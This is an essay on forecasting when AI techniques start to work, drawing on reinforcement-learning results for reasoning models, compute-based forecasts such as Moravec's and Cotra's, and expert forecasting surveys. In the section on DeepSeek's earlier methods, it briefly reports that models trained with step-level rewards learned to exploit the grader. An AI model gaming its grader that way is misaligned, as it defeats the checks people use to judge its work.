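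The replications also show that a model with 7 billion parameters can gain a great deal from reinforcement learning. MiMo-7B outscored DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model. Newer base models may have picked up reasoning from AI-written text on the web, as DeepSeek says could have happened with V3. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B is especially useful because Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public, so it could not have learned from o1's outputs. It scored 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version.

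Some other gains in small models are less certain. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) trained the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, reports that this cost $42 and that the resulting model beat o1-preview on AIME. But the model had already learned from R1, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that most of the gains claimed for reinforcement learning on it were not statistically significant, with DeepScaleR a clear exception. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than 3 percentage points.

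The training recipe can matter as much as the base model. *DAPO* (2025) raised Qwen2.5-32B from near 0% to 50% on AIME, while a plain version of GRPO reached 30%. The last 8 points came from replacing questions on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. The near-zero starting score could mislead forecasters, because a model can fail almost every problem on a hard benchmark and still succeed often enough on its training problems to learn.

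Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to the threshold. The base model's success rate on the training problems matters more directly, and that rate also depends on its pretraining text.

### What pass@k reveals before training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common, a forecaster can estimate its effect by giving the base model many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version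 when each had 128 attempts.

On this evidence, the base model's pass@256 is a rough ceiling for the trained model's score on a single attempt. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and the trained models all scored well below that ceiling. It can still help with forecasting, because it separates benchmarks where a large jump is possible from those where the base model fails even with many attempts.

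An obvious objection is that the base models reached some correct answers by lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained model then kept its lead on the 2025 AIME. Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model solved. They also found the base models' advantage in programming, where guessing rarely passes every test. Guessing probably explains part of that advantage on contest mathematics, but not all of it.

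The ceiling also depends on the order of training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems when they applied it directly to a base model, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) calls the existing evidence on this dispute observational, because nobody had given a model knowledge it lacked and tested whether reinforcement learning then used it.

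Pass@k still seems to be a better predictor than the ordinary score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) shows that repeating the same fine-tuning examples can raise a model's score before reinforcement learning and lower it afterwards. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites pass@k at large k and loss on unseen examples as more informative than the ordinary score. It also cites evidence that overtrained models do poorly because their attempts are too similar. Sixteen nearly identical attempts are little more likely to include a success than one, so the formula in the previous table is too optimistic for such models.

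### Gradual gains in scaling studies

The clearest attempt to link pretraining with reinforcement learning uses chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. They fitted the results with

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

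R is the puzzle score, L is pretraining loss, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the expected score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. The function g gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in compute. This gain depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the amount of pretraining data T.

Pretraining loss closely predicted the ranking of the models' later scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the reference compute. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster. The same pattern appeared when the team trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and applied reinforcement learning at 14 points in its pretraining.

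The benefit of reinforcement learning seems to increase gradually rather than appear at a threshold. Gains were limited when the starting model was weak and grew steadily as it improved. But Shen and colleagues fitted the equation to puzzles of intermediate difficulty and left out the hardest ones, which the models rarely solved and where a sharp threshold would be easiest to see. When the team examined those puzzles separately, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never considered, and sometimes made it more confident in wrong ones.

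Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work after very little pretraining. Their model had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 4 billion tokens, which took about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, from about 2% to 18%. Among runs that started after 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining and differed only in their random seed, some failed, so this threshold, too, was a range of scales.

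On harder competition problems, a model four times as large as the original started with a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the original model's pretraining made the gain much larger. Allowing more attempts per problem did not change the final result, so extra sampling may be a weaker substitute for a better base model than the simple arithmetic suggests.

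A study outside language models suggests caution about extrapolating raw scores. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two games and predicted the results of runs with 10 to 100 times as much compute. The predictions worked for Elo ratings, which compare the agents' results in the same game situations, but not for the raw game score, which didn't rise smoothly. They also doubt that every environment has a usable scaling law.

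Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning benefits from scale, because the model must sometimes succeed for the method to work and small models tend to level off at lower performance. It does not consider the evidence conclusive. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, so a clean experiment would have to control for all of them. The base model's ability clearly matters, but training data can supply much of that ability.

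### Years of attempts before o1

The people who built o1 did not know when the method would start to work. Three of them discuss its history in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview from shortly after the release. Brown says that OpenAI's leaders believed something in this direction had to work and kept investing through setbacks, but that "a lot of that research didn't actually pan out." Lightman was less sure, and Akkaya says the path was not obvious for a long time.

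Interest in reinforcement learning had also faded. Brown recalls that it was the fashionable subject in the second half of the 2010s, after successes in Atari games and Go, but that many researchers lost faith in it when GPT-3 achieved so much without it.

Lightman had spent most of his roughly two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, including with systems built specially for it. Then a model trained with the new method beat all of them. Its written reasoning had also changed. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back. Brown's group had discussed how to build in this ability, but it appeared without special design when they let the model think for longer as a baseline.

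DeepSeek also tried more elaborate methods first. It tried rewarding individual steps, but steps were hard to define and check, and models learned to exploit the grader. It also tried the kind of tree search that had worked in Go, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the model meant to guide the search was hard to train.

These accounts suggest that researchers needed a better base model and also had to discover that a simple reward for correct answers was enough. They had good reasons to try other methods first.

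### How large the jump was

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 by asking how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the gain was about 9. Across benchmarks and model pairs, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100. A gain of 10 equals about eighteen months of growth in training compute, and the full range equals zero to three years.

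Longer answers account for part of this gain. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to the training and to the extra thinking time. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text.

The estimate has serious weaknesses: there are few data points, OpenAI has not said which base models it used, and the method doesn't separate reasoning training from other improvements between releases. The cleaner-looking comparison, between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, probably understates the effect because V3 had partly learned from an earlier version of R1. On AIME, V3 scored 39.2%, well above the 15.6% that R1-Zero scored at the start of its training.

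The gain was broad but uneven. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and most improved by more than 5 percentage points. Scores rose a great deal in mathematics but little in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Answers that a program can check are easier to train on, though Epoch AI warns that this does not predict the gain on every benchmark.

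In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether reasoning models had also changed the pace of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models fit best on its capability index, time horizons and a combined mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

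The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning coding tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five submissions and no outside tools, which may not suit what reasoning models are trained to do. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

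Epoch AI also cautions that several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and that developers increased reinforcement learning and thinking time over the same few months, so the exact growth rate and its cause are uncertain. Still, the change in slope matters a great deal to a forecaster. If the pace had doubled, someone who had predicted the one-off jump but kept the old trend of 8 index points a year would have been 8 points too low after a year, which is more than the 6.6-point difference between V3 and R1.

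### What a forecaster could have computed in 2022 or 2023

A forecaster could have done the success-rate arithmetic in 2022 with public information. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", published that year, reported that Google's PaLM solved about 57% of GSM8K problems. If the problems were equally hard for the model, nearly all would have produced at least one success in 16 attempts, along with enough failures to learn from. Reinforcement learning should therefore already have been workable on grade-school mathematics. The later result from Bansal and colleagues, with a far smaller model, suggests that this conclusion would have been right.

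The date for competition mathematics is harder to estimate. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME. Starting from that score, a slope of 0.3 implies that the best models passed a 1.2% success rate around June 2023 and 12% around June 2024. A slope of 0.15 implies that they passed 1.2% around July 2022 and 12% around July 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview two or three months after these estimated dates for 12%.

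That calculation benefits from hindsight. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2023 had measured a 1.2% success rate on such problems. At the pace of progress then, the rate would have reached 12% in mid-2024 with the steeper slope or mid-2025 with the shallower one, and the forecaster couldn't have told from a single low score which slope applied. Since training might start to work anywhere between those success rates, the forecast would have ranged from "already" to mid-2025. The date could also have been earlier with easier training problems or more attempts, or later if the right recipe took a long time to find.

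A forecast from training compute alone would have done worse. DeepSeek-V2, the 230-billion-parameter model on which reinforcement learning worked, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP. PaLM had already used 2.5 times as much in 2022, but compute was a poor measure of an older model's capability, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V2 showed. DeepSeek also didn't report these experiments until 2025, after the jump.

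The best measurement available in 2023 would have been pass@k on open-weight base models, a measure programming researchers had used since 2021. High pass@256 with low pass@1 would have shown which benchmarks had room for a jump, but not when someone would find a training method to produce it. Even with full access to OpenAI's models, Lightman became convinced only after seeing the method work.

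## Estimating when an unworkable technique becomes usable

It is easier to date when reinforcement learning became workable in hindsight, knowing that it worked and what it needed. A forecaster in 2026 wants to estimate when techniques that still fail will start working. Several people have proposed parts of a method for this, but nobody has published all of it, so the six-step version below is a synthesis.

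1. Name a technique that researchers have described but can't yet make useful. Gwern Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) points to old papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and compute to make it work.
2. Find out what the technique lacks. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, lists the resources a human brain uses and checks which of them AI developers already have.
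3. Choose something measurable that tracks the missing resource. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used pretraining loss.
4. Estimate the level at which the technique would start to work. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave a probability distribution instead of a single number. Emergence laws, the crossover formula and the success-rate arithmetic do the same job for narrower cases.
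5. Project the measure forward to that level. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did this with the price of computing.
6. Add time for engineering and adoption. Cotra's forecast gives the date when the necessary compute becomes available, so any delay comes on top.

### Moravec and the wait for cheap computers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. His evidence came from thirty years of computer vision. A computer running a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line, and one running at 100 MIPS could follow a road.

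Moravec estimated the computing power needed for human intelligence by starting with the retina, which detects edges and motion, as vision programs can. The retina does this at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach that level in the 2020s.

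Moravec had raised this threshold twice, from 10^12 operations per second in 1974 to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he had charted transistor prices falling a hundredfold per decade, and at that rate a hundredfold increase in the threshold means a ten-year delay. By 2009, according to Grace (2015), he thought computers needed another 20 to 30 years to close the gap.

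The hardware forecast has proved fairly accurate. By Barnett's figures, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, ten times Moravec's threshold, though it costs far more than $1,000. But the compute needed to train a model turned out to be a larger obstacle than the compute needed to run it. A computer performing 10^14 operations per second would take about a century to train GPT-3.

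Moravec expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. Such a computer would train GPT-3 in about five weeks but would take 12 years to train Llama 3.1-405B.

He also underestimated how much people would spend on AI. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his threshold, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He therefore expected AI to have to wait for cheaper hardware. In 2025, Epoch AI said that training clusters costing around $10 billion were already under construction.

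### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast was for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. For a neural network, her formula was

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of thinking. Her central estimate for F was about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K and α describe how much training data a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. H is less than a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for learning to plan a career.

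Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The median compute requirement ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on H. She combined these estimates with others based on evolution, the genome and a human lifetime. According to Epoch AI's summary, she gave a 10% probability to all of them being far too low.

The resulting forecast centered on the 2050s, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blames the error mainly on one input. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year, but the later estimate was 3 times as useful. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, which makes each FLOP about 1.7 times as useful every year. She adjusted that figure down, and wrote that she had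 spent less time on this input than on any other.

With compute included, total growth was 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In a simplified calculation with constant growth from GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, the 3.6-fold rate reaches 10^31 FLOP around 2034 and 10^38 around 2046. The 10.7-fold rate reaches them in late 2027 and 2034. An error in the growth rate compounds every year, so it can shift the forecast date as much as an error of many orders of magnitude in the threshold.

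Alexander concludes that the approach was sound because an updated version with corrected growth rates gives a date of about 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the required compute is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The evidence that the original growth rates were wrong is solid, but the evidence that the compute estimate was right is much weaker. The 2030 date comes from a later model by Tom Davidson, which also includes AI speeding up AI research. Alexander tests that date by comparing it with what other forecasters now expect, but the model and the forecasters could all be wrong.

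Karnofsky makes a more modest defense in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the method but still finds it useful. Seeking a bound is reasonable when the threshold is known only to within seven orders of magnitude.

Newer forecasts still project compute growth, but they no longer use the human brain to estimate how much compute is needed. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will take over coding at the leading companies, bases its estimate on time horizons on coding tasks. These are a better proxy because people can measure them on every new model. The required horizon is still a guess. Alexander reports that the group expected AI to seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months.

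### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Finnveden's forecast, also from 2020, was based on test scores rather than comparisons with brains. OpenAI had published results for eight models of different sizes, up to GPT-3, on 11 categories of task. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1, then plotted them against loss. Plotting them against compute would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained even the smallest models on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient. Finnveden then used a scaling law to convert loss into the compute needed by a model with an efficient balance of size and training data.

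Scores rose at similar rates in most categories, except arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a reasoning test whose writers had chosen questions that fooled earlier models. Arithmetic and unscrambling scores stayed flat and then climbed quickly, while ANLI scores had barely begun to rise even with GPT-3. Finnveden didn't trust a straight line to predict any of the three and made no separate forecast for ANLI. He also warned that noisy scores from the bottom of an S-curve can't be used to predict where the curve will bend.

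The general approach has held up. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* tested compute-based forecasts on past data and found that average scores were moderately predictable and scores on single tasks less so. Finnveden guessed that developers could find at least ten times as much text as the roughly one trillion tokens in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This was also right, since Llama 3.1-405B used 15.6 trillion tokens. The conversion from loss to compute was less accurate because it relied on the flawed Kaplan scaling laws, and Finnveden later redrew the graphs with newer scaling laws.

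Erdil argues that extending a trend works better for tasks AI can already do a little, while estimating the resources needed works better for tasks it can't do at all. As a warning, he reproduces a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng that lists what AI could and couldn't do but doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

### A worked date, and how wrong it could be

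Once a forecaster has a threshold, the projection takes one line:

years to wait = ln(threshold / largest run so far) / ln(yearly growth)

Suppose a technique needs a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the largest run so far used 10^26, and compute grows fourfold a year. The wait is ln 10 / ln 4, or 1.7 years. The technique should work already if the true threshold is ten times lower, and the wait is 3.3 years if it is ten times higher.

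Real figures can replace two of those inputs. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The growth rate in the same report is 4.6-fold a year. The table gives the dates for that rate and for both ends of the fourfold-to-sixfold range.

| Threshold | Fourfold growth | 4.6-fold growth | Sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
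| 10^27 FLOP | October 2026 | August 2026 | May 2026 |
| 10^28 FLOP | June 2028 | February 2028 | September 2027 |

Over a period this short, the estimate depends much more on the threshold than on the growth rate. Uncertainty about the size of the largest run adds little. If the threshold is off by a factor of 10 (18 months at 4.6-fold growth a year) and the largest run is off by an independent factor of 3 (nine months), the combined error is about 20 months, less than the sum of 27.

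On this trend, the largest run would have reached about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, past the central threshold. Few closed models have public compute estimates, so nobody outside the companies can confirm that. The forecaster can rule out the lower part of the range only if a run did reach that scale and someone has tried the technique there and found that it still fails. In that case, if every order of magnitude between 10^26 and 10^28 had seemed equally likely at the start, the remaining range runs from 1.6 × 10^27 to 10^28, and the median date moves from August 2026 to July 2027.

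The assumptions that growth stays steady and that the threshold stays fixed are more doubtful than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's conservative scenario has investment leveling off once the clusters under construction are finished. If growth fell to twofold a year, each further tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 1.5. If better methods lower the threshold threefold a year, as the later estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the growth rate to use is closer to 10.7-fold a year, and the tenfold gap closes in about a year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Cotra's model for treating inputs like these as fixed numbers rather than distributions, which made the forecast overconfident.

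### The compute to use a method and the compute to develop it

The compute needed to develop a technique can differ greatly from the compute at which it starts to help. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against text begins to beat the older Kaplan rule at around 10^20 FLOP, but the experiments that established it used about 10^23, a thousand times as much. Chain-of-thought prompting took almost no additional compute to develop, but only for someone who already had a model trained with 10^23 FLOP. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both when there will be enough compute to develop a technique and when models will be large enough to benefit from it. The technique becomes usable at the later of those dates.

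Barnett's catalog of 36 pretraining innovations is the best evidence on how much compute it takes to develop a technique. Its totals cover every model the original researchers trained, including trial versions with a component removed. Some researchers supplied their figures directly.

Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Checking that the answer hasn't changed doesn't require training a whole model. Some of these techniques still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The test of PTD-P, a way of splitting training across many chips, ran on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

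For the remaining innovations, development compute grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the capacity of the hardware researchers used grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the increase. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, which is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

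The largest training runs are growing faster than these experiments. The most compute-intensive innovation in the catalog, a method of predicting several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to develop, about 1% of the compute for Llama 3.1-405B. A company with enough compute to use a new pretraining method therefore usually has enough to develop it, while a university group often doesn't. For the leading companies, the payoff threshold probably determines when a technique becomes usable.

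That conclusion depends on how many experiments fail, which Barnett could not count. If researchers ran a hundred experiments of that size for each success, the total would match the Llama training run. The catalog also covers only open models and leaves out the earlier research that each paper built on.

Erdil tries to estimate the compute needed for the whole search for an algorithm. He estimates from the brain that about 10^15 FLOP per second to run, 10^24 FLOP to train and a human lifetime of data are enough for any task people can do. Developers now have all of these for most tasks, so they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 FLOP. Erdil puts the compute that AI developers have used so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, and assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from there to 10^45.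 Starting from 10^30, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

This is a clever way to make an estimate from almost no information, but the result depends almost entirely on assuming an even spread across orders of magnitude. The method also can't be used to estimate when a particular technique will become usable.

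### How long to allow for adoption

The delay from engineering and adoption is the hardest to estimate, but Barnett's table gives a rough idea. The 17 innovations it lists for DeepSeek-V3 had a median age of about 28 months when DeepSeek published its report on the model in December 2024. DeepSeek introduced one of them in that report, while another, a method for dividing work within a chip, dated from February 2014.

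These ages overstate the delay. Developers had been using the transformer for years before DeepSeek existed, and some of the older ideas had to wait for hardware or larger models, a wait the projection already covers. Copying a method can be much quicker once a rival has shown that it works. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 four months after o1-preview. A delay of a few months to two years seems defensible, and that range contributes about as much uncertainty as a tenfold error in the threshold.

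### Continual learning

Continual learning is a good test of the procedure because people have long wanted it and still disagree about what is missing. A model with this ability would keep updating its parameters from experience after its release, as an employee learns on the job. Normally, a released model's parameters stay fixed until the developer trains it again, although the harness can save notes for the model to reread.

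Gwern predicted in 2022 that continual learning would happen naturally once developers trained large models on a continuous stream of data. A later note on the same page reports that scaling research still strongly supports this prediction, but that nobody yet uses the approach in practice. If Gwern is right, the technique has lacked only scale, and a compute forecast is the right tool for estimating when it will become usable.

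Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model trained to imitate text can't become a real continual learner, and he doubts that modified post-training would fix this. If he is right, continual learning requires a different learning algorithm, and forecasters can't use compute projections to predict when it will arrive.

A third explanation is that the technique nearly works but isn't worth the trouble. Companies replace their models every few months, and training a customer's own copy would have to start again each time. A separate copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B also takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If this explanation is right, forecasters would need to track the cost of keeping many copies and how often developers release new models.

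One usable proxy is catastrophic forgetting, where a model gets worse at its old tasks after training on new material. Researchers can measure how much this happens in open-weight models of several sizes. But low forgetting isn't enough, since a model that fails to learn the new material would also show little forgetting.

The missing proxy is a measure of how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar job from ordinary use, and the level at which this would beat saved notes and periodic retraining. No published estimate of that level appears to exist. Suppose a model needs 1,000 corrections to change a habit and users would tolerate 10. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the number tenfold, the model would need two such increases, or three years at the current rate. If each increase only halved the number, the wait would be ten years. Without measuring how fast the number falls as compute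 grows, a forecaster can't choose between those estimates, even with perfect knowledge of future compute.

The most useful next step would be to measure forgetting and speed of learning in models of different sizes that share a training recipe. If both improved steadily with size, that would favor Gwern's view and give forecasters the rate of improvement. If larger models forgot less but learned no faster from experience, Byrnes's view would look stronger, and compute would be a poor basis for estimating when the technique will become usable.

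## How forecasts fared when scores jumped

Predictions written down before the result are a better test than dates worked out in hindsight. Since 2022, several groups have collected such predictions about benchmark scores. Most came from people who combined trends, news and their own judgment, so they are more a test of what informed people expected than of any one formula.

### The 2022 tournament

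In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited experts on AI and other risks, along with superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. Among other things, they predicted the best scores that models would reach on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (the 57-subject exam) and QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about long passages). The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

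| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on all three benchmarks. If the three results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 2% chance of all three, and the superforecasters' about 0.1%. But scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together, so three surprises are only slightly stronger evidence than one. The experts were somewhat too cautious, and the superforecasters considerably more so. Superforecasters often start by assuming that little will change, which works well in politics but may have hurt them here.

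### The survey for 2025

Two years later, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict five benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyze the results, counted 421 forecasters, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

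| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

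On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The outcome comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, so testing all the best models on all seven might have produced a higher score.

The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters left and suggested two reasons for the Cybench error. Some people hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and had reasoned only that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. Better data on compute wouldn't have prevented the second mistake, which was about what companies would disclose.

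On the logistic scale, forecasters expected about half the actual gain in ability on Cybench and, counting from o3's score, about twice the actual gain on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that SWE-bench Verified scores stopped near 81%, because the models it has run have together solved 87% of the problems.

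Most of the forecasters already knew about the jump on FrontierMath, the survey's apparent best result. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 forecasters, of whom 275 answered after OpenAI announced o3 and 138 before. Two-thirds of them therefore had to predict a rise to about 40% from 24% rather than from 2%. Comparing the two groups' medians would be a much better test of whether anyone predicted the jump.

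The survey's forecasts were still more accurate than the tournament's. They covered only a year, and the participants followed AI closely and had far more trend data by late 2024. Participants' long-run expectations seem to have mattered little, since those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

### A correct score and a missed date

Cotra, who came third in the survey, registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

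A forecaster in that position could have predicted the year-end score correctly and still missed the jump. Suppose the forecaster had expected FrontierMath to go from 2% in mid-December 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, with ability rising steadily on the logistic scale. The distance from 2% to 40% is about 3.5 units on that scale, and 24% lies 79% of the way along it, so the top score would have reached 24% in October 2025. OpenAI announced that score on 20 December 2024, almost ten months earlier.

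The year-end forecast would have been correct anyway, because progress was slow for the rest of the year. The rise from 24% to 40.7% required only about a fifth of the total gain in ability.

The timing error depends on which measurement counts as the jump. In its own test, Epoch AI scored the o3 version released in April 2025 at about 10%. The steady path passes 10% in mid-June, so by that measure the forecast would have been only two months late.

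A forecast of the year-end score doesn't show whether the forecaster expected an early jump or a gradual climb. Survey questions about when the top score will first pass 10%, 25% and 50% would show this, and the answers would be more useful to anyone who needs time to prepare.

### Fifteen hard programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked them to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

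A model had matched a five-year forecast within weeks, but the test was very small. A reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The chance is higher when several companies test models and the forecast is for the best result. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but one score on 15 problems is too little evidence to estimate by how much.

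The same comment contains a clue that was available beforehand. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Counting every problem solved by at least one model, much as pass@k does across one model's attempts, gives a score of 20%, already above the median forecast for the following year. Pooling can help show that a forecast is too low, but it is a poor way to predict when a single model will reach the pooled score. On SWE-bench Verified, the pooled score was 87%, and no single model reached it by the end of 2025.

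### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index would rise from 154 to 169, and the longest time horizon from just under five hours to 24. She noted that the index had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast mostly extended the trend.

The index has stayed slightly above a straight line from 154 in January to 169 in December. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored two or three points above the line in the spring, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at the start of September, when the line was at 164.

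Cotra's forecasts for individual benchmarks, which she derived from the index, did worse. She calculated that an index score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, and she expected the real figure to be nearer 80%. For the harder Tier 4, she used whatever score the index implied. That forecast was much too low, even though her forecast of general ability was good. OpenAI has since reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, a model three points below her predicted index score.

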